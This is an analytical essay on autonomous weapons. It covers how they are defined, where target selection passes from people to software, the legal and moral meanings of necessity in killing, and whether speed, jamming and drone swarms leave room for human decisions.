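# Lethal decisions by AI systems and the argument from necessity

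## What does it mean for a machine to decide to kill?

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Armies have had simple ones, such as landmines, for decades, and a drone can now carry a computer that recognises objects on camera. Since 2013, states have discussed what to do about such weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty on arms that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. People who defend these weapons often say there is no alternative, because a missile arrives too fast for anyone to think, jamming can cut a drone off from its pilot, or the enemy will build them anyway. Such claims, if they succeed, justify letting a machine decide who dies. But "decide" can mean several things, and some are much easier to justify than others.

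The two best-known definitions of autonomous weapons are nearly the same. According to Outlook India (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation with a special role in the law of war, defines them as weapons that can select targets and apply force to them without further human intervention. The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 describes a system that "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator" ("engage" means attack), and expressly includes systems that an operator can watch and override. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, call this the standard view and point out that it covers a wide range of systems, including missiles that home on radar emissions and systems that shoot down incoming missiles. This definition does not require AI, so even a purely mechanical device can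 qualify.

Such a weapon identifies what to attack using a target profile, the set of sensor features that it treats as marking a target. Its sensors register heat, shape, movement or speed, and it attacks if the readings match the stored profile closely enough. A profile may describe the signal of a certain radar, the outline of a tank or a human being. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) calls for a ban on weapons with profiles that describe people.

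Many sophisticated weapons fall outside the definition. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a US think tank, gives the example of a loitering munition whose target a person has already picked. This is a flying warhead that circles and waits for the right moment to strike. Decision-support software also falls outside the definition. It finds, ranks or recommends targets, and a human formally approves each attack. The software may do most of the analysis needed to choose a target, but it does not attack anything by itself.

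### One strike, step by step

Suppose an army wants to use armed drones to destroy the mobile rocket launchers that have been shelling a town. Officers first choose an area and a period, such as a stretch of forest road for the next three hours. A drone flies there and its camera registers some shapes (detection). Someone or something has to work out whether each shape is a launcher, a lorry or a van (classification) and, if there are several launchers, which of them to hit (selection). The next steps are approval, which is consent to attack that vehicle, and release of the weapon. It may still be possible to abort the attack before impact, for instance if children run up to the launcher.

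US military writing divides an attack into the steps find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. This section divides it more finely, which makes it easier to see where a choice can pass from a person to software.

| Step | Piloted drone | Decision-support system | Autonomous weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of area | Person | Person, perhaps on the software's advice | Person, before activation |
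| Detection | Person watching video, perhaps with software's help | Mostly software | Software |
| Classification | Person | Software proposes, person checks | Software, using a profile that people built |
| Selection | Person | Software ranks, person chooses | Software |
| Approval | Person | Person | Person approves the mission, nobody approves the particular target |
| Release | Person | Person, or software after approval | Software |
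| Chance to abort | Person, while the link holds | Person, if the weapon allows it | Person if supervising, otherwise only software |

Real systems don't fit neatly into the columns. Aurel Sari, a professor of international law, describes two in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026). The Israeli Harpy can fly to an area without anybody knowing where a target is. It circles, searches for radar emissions, compares them with a library of hostile signatures and dives on a match, or breaks off if the radar goes silent. The SPICE-250, a guided bomb, has a mode in which it learns what a type of target looks like before the strike and then compares its camera images with what it learned. In both cases, people decided beforehand what sort of thing was a lawful target and how confident a match had to be. Sari concludes that neither identification nor selection is ever wholly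 automatic, even in a genuinely autonomous weapon, and that it is useful to ask which parts of each humans have handed over to the machine.

Soldiers and diplomats usually describe the handover in terms of a loop. A human is in the loop if they must approve each attack, on the loop if they can watch and stop it, and out of the loop if they can do neither once the weapon is active. In the first two columns of the table, a person is in the loop, while the operator of an autonomous weapon is on the loop or out of it.

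These classes are not settled in law, as Outlook India notes, and how much control a person really has depends on the design, the deployment and whether there is time to step in. A weapon can also change class in flight. An operator who can stop a drone by radio is on the loop, but loses that control if somebody jams the radio.

### Where the definitions give way

The difference between choosing a target and describing a kind of target matters a great deal, and in 2026 people publicly disputed how the Pentagon draws it. A falling-out between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic had brought the subject to the attention of non-specialists. In June President Trump directed the military to adopt AI faster, as Weaver reported in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* (2026), and by July the Pentagon was conducting a 90-day review of its directive.

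*The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues for keeping the existing categories and sharpening them. One of these is the "semi-autonomous" weapon, which may attack only what an operator has selected, though the operator may select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. Tan imagines a brigade that launches a drone swarm at a tank formation spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. Tan thinks that letting the swarm search the area for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation would arguably break the chain of human judgment, and that it is unclear whether the commander who approved the original target would answer for an unlawful strike. The swarm would then be looking for its own targets instead of attacking a chosen one, because the tanks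 had moved and not because anyone had changed its software.

Tan also worries about any definition tied to the weapon itself. If AI agents gather the data, plan the operation and propose the attack, much of the autonomy lies in steps that come before any weapon is used, and the directive does not make clear where that autonomy fits.

The states in the Geneva talks also had to distinguish between a group and a category. In September 2026 their Group of Governmental Experts agreed on a non-binding text that includes a working characterisation of lethal autonomous weapons. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* put the number of states at 128 and quoted a complaint from the campaign group Stop Killer Robots that the text had been substantially diluted in the last hours. Shortly before the adoption, the chair read out his understanding of the wording, which is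 recorded in an unofficial United Nations transcript. On his reading, if the personnel have themselves picked out a group of targets, such as a particular formation, they have chosen the targets. If they have only given the system a category, within which it determines what to attack, the weapon counts as autonomous. The distinction is sensible, but it doesn't settle what Tan's brigade should do about the scattered tanks.

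Other definitions are far more demanding. The British defence ministry once reserved "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", which allowed it to say easily that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons. Lundgren and Wood reasonably object that nobody should design a definition so that nothing meets it. They are less convincing against the philosophers Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard, who in 2022 defined an autonomous weapon as an artificial agent able to change its own internal states in pursuit of a goal. Lundgren and Wood reply that nobody could test such a weapon adequately, so the definition would make every autonomous weapon illegal from the start. But Taddeo and Blanchard do not require a weapon to be able to rewrite its own rules, only to change its internal states, which any device with a memory does.

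Lundgren and Wood propose a base definition close to the American one, with two changes. It covers only "machine-based" systems, because the American wording taken literally would include a combat dog, and it adds "if properly functioning" so that the rules still cover a broken weapon. A writer then adds to this base whatever the question requires, such as which functions are autonomous or whether the weapon targets people or objects.

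They also warn that whether something is "lethal" depends on its use as well as its design. A household hammer can kill, and high explosive may kill nobody if the crew fires it at an empty vehicle. A weapon that searches only for tanks will kill the people inside them. Here, a lethal decision therefore means the choice to attack a particular person, or an object with people in it, with force likely to kill.

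### Why the particular target matters

Two rules of the law of war explain much of the concern about who makes that choice. One is distinction, the duty to attack only fighters and military objects. This is difficult for a weapon with a target profile because an object's status can change while its appearance stays the same. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then goes back to carrying civilian passengers.

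Proportionality applies when the target is lawful. It forbids an attack if the attacker expects it to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. Attacking a launcher may be permissible in an empty field but not beside a crowded clinic, so assessing proportionality requires knowing what is around the target.

The law also requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify their targets. In his Lieber Institute article, Sari divides this duty into gathering information, judging its reliability, classifying the target under the law, and confirming that the object about to be struck is the one that was classified. A person who picks the target can finish all four steps before launch, but if the weapon picks it, the last step must come after activation, because at activation there is not yet a particular vehicle to confirm.

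### Who decides?

When people report that "the machine decided", they may mean that it weighed reasons and formed an intention, as a person does, or only that its processing determined what the weapon struck. In either case, a commander also decided to activate the weapon, though perhaps without knowing which target it would strike, or when and where, as Anews explains. In the reported Russian strike on a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026, people seem to have sent the drone to the station and software seems to have picked the object to hit, so it is partly right to say that the people decided and partly right to say that the software did.

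One school holds that weapons never decide anything. Lundgren and Wood say it "should be settled" that machines do not make decisions in any philosophically, ethically or legally relevant sense and only "execute processes". There is a good deal to be said for this. People chose the profile, the threshold, the area and the hours, and the weapon did what those choices led it to do. The law takes the same line on responsibility: the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), an earlier draft from the Geneva talks, states that the law of war places obligations on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, "not on machines". Talk of machines deciding can hand a careless commander an excuse. (Lundgren and Wood assert the philosophical part more than they argue for it, and at one point they add "so far".)

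The opposing view is that selecting the victim is the decision that matters, whatever we call the process that does it. Whoever activates the weapon has set a rule, but the rule does not identify a particular person, just as a legislature that sets the penalty for murder has not convicted anyone. Facts such as whether a vehicle is a launcher, who is sitting in it and who is walking past emerge after activation, and whatever processes those facts determines who dies.

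The ICRC's legal position is nonetheless meant to keep the decision with people. According to Sari, the ICRC treats each attack as beginning at activation, and requires the user to be satisfied at that moment that every strike the weapon might make, anywhere in its area and at any time during its operation, would be lawful. This is why it proposes strict limits on targets, area and duration. Sari answers that there is nothing to classify yet at activation. He adds that the ICRC itself wants attackers to keep gathering and assessing information during an attack, and that when a weapon picks its own targets, only the machine is there to do this.

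I suspect the two positions conflict less than Sari suggests.

A commander can be answerable for a check that a machine carries out, much as for one that a subordinate carries out, but cannot make the check in advance. The ICRC's limits are a way of making it reasonable for the commander to accept responsibility for the machine's check.

In what follows, a machine makes a lethal decision when its processing determines that a particular person, or an object with people in it, will be attacked, and no human has already chosen that target. This definition implies nothing about whether machines have minds and doesn't change who is legally or morally to blame, so Lundgren and Wood could accept it as a description even if they dislike the verb "decide". Oddly, it means that a landmine makes lethal decisions too, with a pressure plate as its sensor and "anything heavy enough" as its target profile.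 That seems acceptable, since the old complaint against mines is that they cannot tell a soldier from a child. A drone with a camera may be able to take far more into account before it attacks, but in both cases the person who activated the weapon did not choose whom it killed.

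## What does necessity mean when someone is killed?

A killing can only be necessary for something, such as winning a battle or saving a hostage. A soldier, a police officer and a defence minister may all say there was no alternative, and still differ over what the killing was for, which alternatives they had to consider and who has the authority to rule later that they were wrong. Of the five meanings below, four come from law, and the fifth, strategic necessity, is a political claim about which weapons a state must have.

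| Meaning | Necessary for what? | Who judges, and when? | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military necessity | Defeating the enemy | The commander before the attack, perhaps a court afterwards | Permits force within the law of war, and limits it |
| Law-enforcement necessity | Protecting life | The officer on the spot, then investigators and courts | Limits: a killing that fails the test is unlawful |
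| Necessity in a state's self-defence | Stopping an armed attack | The government beforehand, then other states and international courts | Permits a state to use force, and limits how much |
| Necessity defence | Averting a greater evil | A court, after the act | Excuses a breach of the rules, or in some legal systems justifies it |
| Strategic necessity | Keeping up with a rival | Governments and their advisers, often years ahead | None in law |

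### Necessity within the laws of war

During the American Civil War, President Lincoln asked the jurist Francis Lieber to draft instructions for the Union army. Article 14 of the resulting *Lieber Code* (1863) defines military necessity as the need for measures "indispensable for securing the ends of the war" that are also "lawful according to the modern law and usages of war". Torturing prisoners to extort confessions would not qualify, even if an officer could prove that it would shorten the war, because article 16 excludes it, along with poison and the wanton devastation of a district.

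In this tradition, necessity limits violence as well as permitting it. Saxon (2016), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law*, finds this idea in two eighteenth-century writers. The jurist Emerich de Vattel held that the right to use violence in war extends only as far as the situation requires, and Rousseau held that war gives only the rights needed to achieve its object.

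German writers later developed a much more permissive doctrine, *Kriegsraison*, under which the necessities of war override the rules of war. An American tribunal at Nuremberg rejected it in 1948. The United Nations War Crimes Commission's *The Hostages Trial* (1949) covers the case, in which the accused were German generals who had commanded in the occupied Balkans and Norway. It includes an order by General Franz Boehme to shoot 100 prisoners or hostages for each German killed in Serbia and 50 for each one wounded. In October 1941 Boehme told his superior, Field Marshal Wilhelm List, that his men were shooting about 2,000 Communists and Jews in reprisal for the deaths of 22 soldiers.

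The defendants treated military necessity as a complete justification and thought it was up to them to decide what was necessary. The judges agreed that necessity permits "any amount and kind of force to compel the complete submission of the enemy", but only within the laws of war. They held that commanders must follow those laws "even if it results in the loss of a battle or even a war". List had asked for more troops, and the High Command had told him to use harsher measures instead. The judges replied that an occupier without enough troops could limit its operations or withdraw.

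So List did have an alternative, which was to give up some territory. People who say they have no choice often mean they have no other way to get what they want.

(The judgment is not otherwise a model of restraint. The judges accepted that an occupier could shoot hostages and reprisal prisoners as a last resort. The Fourth Geneva Convention prohibited hostage-taking the following year.)

The judges acquitted General Lothar Rendulic on one charge, which concerned his army's retreat through the Norwegian province of Finnmark in 1944. The army destroyed the province's housing, bridges and ports to hinder a Soviet pursuit that never came in the expected strength. The judges thought the facts, in retrospect, could well show that there had been no military necessity for this. But the Hague Regulations of 1907 forbid the destruction of enemy property except where the necessities of war urgently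 require it, an exception missing from the rule protecting civilians' lives. Rendulic could honestly have concluded, from what he knew at the time, that the exception applied.

This way of judging a commander is awkward to apply to an autonomous weapon, because the commander has to make an honest judgment before activating it, when there is no particular target yet.

### When police may kill

The standard for police is far stricter. The United Nations Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms, which a UN crime congress adopted in 1990, allow officers to shoot with intent to kill only "when strictly unavoidable in order to protect life" (principle 9). Article 2(2) of the European Convention on Human Rights requires any force that causes death to be "no more than absolutely necessary" to defend someone from unlawful violence, to make a lawful arrest or prevent an escape, or to lawfully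 put down a riot or insurrection.

The European Court of Human Rights has narrowed the European list, which looks wider as written. In Nachova v. Bulgaria (2005), it held that police may not shoot a fugitive who poses no threat to life or limb and is not suspected of a violent offence, even if he then gets away. Soldiers, by contrast, may fire on retreating enemy troops. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) also counts imminence as part of the police test. An intentionally lethal shot is not strictly unavoidable unless the officer honestly believes that the suspect is about to, for example, shoot a hostage or detonate a bomb.

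Whether a killing counts as necessary also depends on how far back a court looks. *McCann and Others v. the United Kingdom* (1995), in which the European Court quoted principle 9, concerned three members of the IRA whom British soldiers shot dead in Gibraltar in 1988. The soldiers thought the three were about to set off a car bomb by remote control, but none of them had a detonator or a gun. The Court accepted that the soldiers' belief was honest and did not find that their shots in themselves violated the Convention. By ten votes to nine, it nevertheless found that Britain had violated the right to life because of how the authorities had planned and controlled the operation. They could have stopped the suspects at the border, for example, and they had given the soldiers mistaken assessments as if these were certain. A shot may thus be unavoidable for the person who fires it even though those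 who planned the operation could have prevented it.

### Attacks on states, and pleas after the act

In 1837 British forces crossed the Niagara River into American territory and destroyed the *Caroline*, a steamer that had been supplying rebels in Canada. Britain claimed self-defence. In 1841 Daniel Webster, the US secretary of state, replied that Britain would have to show a necessity "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation", a formula lawyers still quote. Britain would also have to show that its forces had done nothing unreasonable or excessive.

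Webster's formula concerns whether a state may use force against another state at all. The government that feels threatened judges first, but its judgment is not final. In the Oil Platforms case (2003), the International Court of Justice treated necessity in self-defence as a strict and objective requirement that leaves the state no discretion. A good claim of self-defence also does not permit a state to do anything more on the battlefield. In another passage of the Nuremberg judgment reproduced by the United Nations War Crimes Commission, the judges held that the same rules of war apply whatever the cause of the war, even if one side began it criminally.

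Someone who pleads necessity admits doing what the law normally forbids, but argues that it was the only way to avert something worse. Legal systems differ on what a successful plea establishes. Section 34 of the German criminal code makes the act lawful, while section 35 leaves it unlawful but excuses the person. In R v Dudley and Stephens (1884), English judges denied the defence altogether to two shipwrecked sailors who had killed and eaten a cabin boy to stay alive. The Crown then commuted their death sentences to six months in prison.

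States can make a similar plea when they break an international obligation. Article 25 of the Articles on State Responsibility, which the International Law Commission (a UN body of jurists) completed in 2001, allows the plea only if the breach was "the only way" to safeguard an essential interest against "a grave and imminent peril" and did not seriously impair an essential interest of the states owed the obligation, or of the international community. A state that contributed to the situation cannot use the plea. The Commission's commentary adds that the plea is unavailable against some humanitarian rules, even where they do not mention it, because states wrote them for such dangerous situations. This seems right, since states knew when they wrote the laws of war that armies would sometimes be desperate.

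No treaty defines strategic necessity. Article 5 of the Lieber Code expresses a similar idea, "To save the country is paramount to all other considerations", though in a passage on how severe martial law may be. Schmitt and Thurnher (2013), who taught law at the US Naval War College, gave a modern version in *Out of the Loop*. They wrote that a force without fully autonomous weapons will inevitably observe, decide and act more slowly than its enemy, and so lose the initiative. In their view, no fully autonomous weapon had yet moved beyond the design stage.

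Schmitt and Thurnher's claim is a forecast about future wars, and a government has to assess that forecast long before anyone activates a weapon. They used it to argue against a ban, and did not present it as a licence for unlawful killing. They expected the existing law of war to prohibit some autonomous weapons and to restrict how armies use the rest.

### What would make a killing morally necessary?

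None of these legal texts explains how to compare two options when the gentler one is also less likely to work. Lazar (2012) offers an account in *Necessity in Self-Defense and War*, starting from the common view that a defender may inflict only the least harm that will avert the threat. On this view, killing an attacker is unnecessary if breaking her leg would stop her. Lazar argues that the view is inadequate because it leaves out several things.

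One is that harms to different people have different moral weight. An unjustified attacker's interests count for less than her victim's, and bystanders have strong protection because they have nothing to do with the attack. Another is what the defender could have known. Suppose he shoots an attacker dead when a button hidden under his desk would have raised an impenetrable barrier between them, and he had no way of knowing about the button. Judged by all the facts, the killing was unnecessary. Lazar prefers to judge by the evidence available to a reasonable person in the defender's position, partly because some non-lethal method almost always exists if only the defender knew how to use it. (The Nuremberg judges were a little kinder to Rendulic, since they spoke of his honest judgment.)

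The hardest problem is how to account for the chance of success. In one of Lazar's examples, a defender can either disarm his attacker, breaking her rib, with a 0.5 probability of success, or shoot her dead with a 0.9 probability of success. If he must use the least harmful option with any chance of success, he has to try disarming her. But if he may use whichever proportionate option is most likely to work, he could kill her even if disarming her had a 0.85 probability of success. Lazar rejects both rules. He also rejects any fixed cut-off between them, because the same problem would arise for cases just above and below it.

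His own condition compares the options in pairs. A harm is necessary only if a reasonable person with the defender's evidence would judge that every less harmful option adds more risk to the victims than the reduction in harm justifies.

### A worked comparison

Suppose that an attacker will kill someone unless a guard stops him. A lethal shot stops him with probability 0.98 and kills him with probability 0.90. Physical restraint stops him with probability 0.95 and kills him with probability 0.05. (Lazar does not use these figures.)

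If the guard shoots, the attacker's risk of death rises by 0.85 and the victim's falls by 0.03. Let *w* be the number of times that the victim's life outweighs the attacker's. The shot is necessary only if

*w* × (0.98 − 0.95) ≥ 0.90 − 0.05,

which means that *w* must be at least 0.85 / 0.03, or about 28.

By this calculation, anyone who calls the shot necessary has to believe that the victim's life is worth 28 times that of the person trying to take it. Some people will accept that, at least if the attacker is fully to blame. Lazar doesn't set a ratio, but he finds it implausible that a defender may kill rather than break a rib for an extra 0.05 chance of safety.

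The shot looks quite different beside the option of doing nothing. It then protects the victim with probability 0.98 at a 0.90 risk to the attacker, so it would be justified even if the two lives counted equally. In Lazar's terms it is proportionate, because the threat is serious enough to warrant that much harm, but it may still be unnecessary because restraint is available. (Proportionality here includes the harm to the attacker. The law-of-war duty of the same name concerns harm to civilians.)

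The answer depends heavily on the details. If restraint worked with probability only 0.60, *w* would need to be a little over 2. If the attacker threatened ten people at once, the original threshold of 28 would fall to about 2.8. If, in the original case, the shot also carried a 0.02 risk of killing a bystander, whose life we count as equal to the victim's, the net saving would be only 0.01 of a life and *w* would have to reach 85. The same would be true if there were no bystander but the guard had underestimated restraint's chance of success by two percentage points, and nobody can estimate it that precisely in a real emergency. If the attacker threatened only a robot, the shot would protect no life.

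### Enemy fighters

If the attacker is instead an enemy soldier, and the guard is a patrol that could capture him at slightly greater risk to itself, the patrol does not have to weigh capture against killing on the usual reading of the law of war. Article 15 of the Lieber Code permits "all direct destruction of life or limb" of armed enemies. Its requirement that deaths be incidentally "unavoidable" applies only to other people.

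Modern treaty law has the same structure. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires attackers to take precautions to minimise harm to civilians. As Lazar observes, this discounts the interests of enemy combatants almost entirely. The 0.85 drops out of the inequality above, and shooting passes for any value of *w*. An enemy soldier may be shot even if he is threatening no one, for example while he is asleep or cooking dinner, unless he has surrendered, been taken prisoner, or been left defenceless by wounds or sickness.

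Even for civilians, Lazar thinks that part of article 57 makes the wrong comparison. Between military objectives that offer a similar advantage, article 57(3) requires the attacker to choose the one that endangers civilians least. If the advantages are not similar, the more harmful choice may go ahead, within the limits of proportionality. Lazar imagines twenty elite fighters hiding in a block of flats with fifty civilians. Artillery would probably get all the fighters and kill many of the civilians, whereas snipers would spare the civilians but let a few fighters escape. He objects that no increase in civilian harm, however large, would then rule out the artillery. (It is an odd example, since the two options are different means of attacking the same objective, and a separate clause governs means. That clause requires all feasible precautions, and Lazar prefers it anyway.)

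There may be good moral reasons for the law to permit killings in war that the standard for individual self-defence would forbid. Lazar points out that killing one particular enemy soldier usually contributes little to victory, and that soldiers often cannot know whether their own side's cause is just. If each killing in war had to meet the standard for individual self-defence, hardly any would, and a country justly defending itself could not fight. He concludes that soldiers need a more permissive standard.

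He also applies the condition to armed forces as groups. Suppose three people each face an attacker. Alone, each can survive only by killing, but together they could subdue all three attackers without killing anyone. If the three are acting as a group, they ought to subdue the attackers. The same reasoning could apply to an army that has sent only an attack drone. The drone's operator may have no means of taking a prisoner, but the army might have been able to send a patrol that could take one.

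### Must soldiers capture an enemy when they can?

In 2009 the ICRC published guidance on when civilians who take part in fighting lose their protection from attack. Section IX also covers how much force soldiers may use against anyone they may lawfully attack. That force must not exceed "what is actually necessary to accomplish a legitimate military purpose" in the circumstances. One example is an unarmed civilian who sits in a restaurant and passes targeting information by telephone to an attacking air force. He is probably a lawful target. But if the other side firmly controls the area, its troops may be able to arrest him without additional risk to themselves or anyone else. In that case, under the guidance, they should arrest him instead of killing him.

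The jurist Jean Pictet had argued for a similar rule in the 1980s, that soldiers should not wound an enemy they can capture, or kill one they can wound, if the result is the same. Supporters can also cite the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which banned small explosive bullets. As Saxon notes, its signatories agreed that it is sufficient in war to disable the greatest number of men. In 2006 Israel's Supreme Court held that the army may not kill a civilian who is taking part in hostilities if it can use less harmful means. In 2013 Ryan Goodman, an American law professor, defended a limited duty to capture under the law of war.

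The critics replied that no such duty exists. W. Hays Parks, a longtime Pentagon lawyer, called his 2010 article on section IX "No Mandate, No Expertise, and Legally Incorrect". No treaty obliges soldiers to try capture first, and states had not agreed to the guidance. In the critics' view, the ICRC had applied a police standard to soldiers, who may not know whether the man in front of them has a grenade and could die while they hesitate. Schmitt and Thurnher describe the law of war as rules that already balance military necessity against humanity. If that is correct, a soldier who has followed all the rules has no further test of necessity to pass. Schmitt also argued against a general duty to capture in a reply to Goodman.

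The critics seem to have the better case on the law as it stood in 2009. Article 15 of the Lieber Code mentions both killing armed enemies and capturing them, without ranking one above the other. Pictet's rule is attractive, but states never wrote it into a treaty.

Still, the two sides are closer than Parks's title suggests. The guidance accepts that commanders can hardly ask their troops to take additional risks to capture an armed enemy alive, and it says section IX is unlikely to make much difference in large battles. In the worked comparison, restraint raised the victim's risk of death by 0.03. If the soldiers bore that added risk instead, section IX would not require restraint, though Lazar's condition for individual self-defence might. Section IX matters mainly when capture is as safe as killing.

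An autonomous weapon would make even this modest rule hard to follow. A target profile may describe a man with a rifle, but whether a patrol could safely arrest him depends on where the patrol is and who controls the street. Someone would have to consider that before the weapon is activated, without yet knowing who the man is.

### When the meaning changes partway through

Consider this argument:

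1. Rivals are building autonomous weapons, so our army needs them too.
2. Whatever the army needs is a military necessity.
3. Military necessity permits the killing of enemy fighters.
4. So it was necessary for the weapon to kill this man.

The first step concerns strategic necessity and, if true, gives the state a reason to acquire the weapons. The second leaves out the half of Lieber's definition that requires lawfulness. A useful weapon must still be lawful, and so must each use of it. The third is true within the law of war, but it would be equally true if a rifleman had fired the shot, so it gives no reason to let a machine choose the target. If the conclusion uses "necessary" in Lazar's sense, it depends on what else anyone could have done about this man, which isn't covered in any of the earlier steps.

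Opponents of autonomous weapons can make a similar mistake by arguing that the strike was unlawful because soldiers could have avoided killing the man by arresting him. This would be a strong argument against a police force, but in a battle it needs support from either section IX of the ICRC's guidance or a moral argument that the law should change. Governments can make the opposite mistake when they call criminals enemy fighters and claim the freedom to kill that soldiers have in war.

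The necessity defence is a problem when planners rely on it in advance, because a court that accepts it is judging one act in one emergency after it happened. A ministry that writes the same exception into a weapon's standing instructions needs a separate argument, since it is asking for permission to act in emergencies that nobody has yet seen.

Webster's phrase "no moment for deliberation" can also be misused. It describes a ship's crew with a missile seconds away quite well, but Webster was asking whether a state could use force on another's territory, and the navy had years to decide which defences to fit and how a person might override them. Under Article 25, a state that contributed to the emergency cannot plead necessity. By the same reasoning, a navy that chose a weapon with no means of stopping it could not excuse a mistaken attack by saying that nobody could stop it.

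## Do speed, jamming and numbers leave no room for a human decision?

The operational argument holds that in some fights a human decision is physically impossible. Its best example is the ship's crew with a missile seconds away. Besides speed, its advocates point to jamming and to attacks with so many drones that nobody could pick a target for each. If the argument is right, an army that insists on a human decision in these conditions will get no decision, and its own people may die as a result.

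The argument from necessity is stronger than the claim that autonomous weapons are cheap or convenient. But it depends on facts about particular weapons, such as how fast they fly and how far away their operators can see them, so it can be true of one weapon but not of another with the same computer.

### Forty-four seconds

A missile that skims the sea stays below the horizon until it is quite close. If a ship's radar is 25 metres above the water and the missile flies at 5 metres, the radar can first detect it at 4.1 × (√25 + √5), or about 30 kilometres. At 680 metres per second, about twice the speed of sound, the missile covers that distance in 30,000 / 680, or about 44 seconds.

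Many warships carry Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that fires about 75 rounds a second at whatever gets past the ship's other weapons. Once the crew switches it to automatic, its radar searches the sky, and its computer works out from an object's speed and course whether it is heading for the ship. If it is, the gun opens fire, and the radar follows both the target and the bullets so that the computer can correct the aim. Saxon quotes a US Navy description saying that Phalanx performs every step itself, from searching for targets to checking that it has destroyed them. Saxon also cites a 2015 count by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, who found that at least thirty countries had human-supervised automatic defences for attacks that might be too fast for people to answer.

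Forty-four seconds is sometimes enough time for an officer to approve a launch. Suppose the ship's crew wants to destroy the missile when it is 5 kilometres away, using an interceptor that takes 5 seconds to get there, and the radar needs 5 seconds to confirm the detection. The missile reaches the 5-kilometre mark after about 37 seconds, so the officer has about 27 seconds to decide.

But if eight missiles arrive together and the officer has to approve each launch in turn, that leaves little more than 3 seconds for each. If the radar first picks up a single missile at 10 kilometres, the missile reaches the 5-kilometre mark in just over 7 seconds, while the radar and interceptor alone need 10. Then only the gun can help, and the missile spends about 3 seconds in the last 2 kilometres. Nobody can usefully approve each burst of fire in that time. The crew has to decide earlier, by switching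 the gun to automatic when it expects an attack. (Some defenders of autonomy imagine a hypersonic missile that leaves 90 seconds, which is about twice what this ship has at best.)

A very hurried approval might not be worth much anyway, because an officer with three seconds to approve a launch is mostly trusting the radar. Trabucco and Heller, in *Beyond the Ban*, cite research in which the stress of combat led people to act without checking the consequences.

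Many attacks are far slower. The Shahed, a propeller-driven attack drone that Russia has launched at Ukraine in large numbers, flies at about 50 metres per second, so it would need ten minutes to cover the same 30 kilometres. Ukraine's defence ministry said in June 2026 that its new interceptor drones could fly much of an interception by themselves, but Outlook India reported that an operator still selected the incoming drone and gave the command to attack.

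### When the radio link fails

The pilot of a small attack drone watches video from its camera and steers it by radio. The link tends to get worse near the target, because hills and buildings block the signal as the drone descends, and the drone gets closer to any jammer protecting the target. In open air, a radio signal weakens with the square of the distance, so a jammer 100 metres from the drone reaches it 10,000 times more strongly than an equally powerful transmitter 10 kilometres away.

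Terminal guidance lets a drone keep steering towards its target if the radio link fails. The pilot chooses a vehicle on the screen and locks on to it, and software stores what the vehicle looks like. The software then searches each new camera frame for the best match and steers the drone towards it, without needing a radio.

Both Russia and Ukraine now use this routinely, according to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*. In June 2025, the Institute for the Study of War, a US think tank, still titled its survey of both sides' drones *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*. But in September 2026 Ukraine's defence ministry said that successful strikes with AI guidance had increased tenfold since the start of the year. In the ministry's tests that month, each drone had to lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away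 and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. The ministry said that a human decides whether to use the technology.

If the drone flies at 30 metres per second and loses its link 500 metres from the vehicle, it arrives after 500 / 30, or about 17 seconds. This is less time than in the ship's case, but the pilot has already chosen the target, so nobody needs to choose one in those 17 seconds. The software is carrying out the pilot's lethal decision.

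| Situation | Distance | Speed | Time left | What waiting may cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile approaching a ship | 30 km | 680 m/s | 44 s | The crew's lives |
| Same missile, seen late | 10 km | 680 m/s | 15 s | The crew's lives |
| Shahed approaching a town | 30 km | 50 m/s | 10 min | Lives in the town |
| Attack drone that has lost its link | 500 m | 30 m/s | 17 s | Perhaps only the strike |

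The pilot does lose the chance to abort. In 17 seconds a running child can cover more than 80 metres and a car in a town about 250 metres, so the street may look different by the time the drone arrives. This loss is real but not new, since gunners have never been able to call back a shell, and a shell can be in the air for more than 17 seconds.

The difference between finishing an attack and choosing a target can also disappear in flight. A vehicle may drive behind smoke or trees, and the software may lock on to a similar one when the view clears. If its designers programmed it to look for any vehicle of the same type, it is now choosing a target that no pilot has seen. NZ Herald reported a related fear among Ukrainian soldiers that malfunctioning drones might hit their own forces, at a time when a pilot still had to lock on first. If designers want to keep the decision with the pilot, the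 drone should break off when it loses the vehicle, at least unless it can identify the same one again with very high confidence.

### More drones than people

Suppose that *n* drones attack a base within *T* seconds, and that a person needs *d* seconds to look at each one and approve shooting it down. The base then needs *n* × *d* / *T* people. If 50 drones arrive within a minute and each takes 10 seconds to review, the base needs nine people. For 500 drones it would need 84, and few bases could keep that many people on standby.

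One person could instead approve shooting down a group of drones. If the operator sees fifty drones approaching from the east, checks that no friendly aircraft are among them and orders the guns to fire, the operator has chosen the targets, at least on the reading the chair gave in Geneva. If the order covers anything that flies in from the east during the next hour, the operator has only chosen a category, and the guns select the targets. An operator at a base under repeated attack may find it hard to avoid giving the broader order.

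Some automatic guns do less. JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* (2026) gives the example of Bullfrog, which the US Marine Corps selected in July 2026. Bullfrog detects and tracks drones and aims a firearm at them automatically. This automates the hardest part of shooting at a small, fast drone, and a marine could still decide whether to fire.

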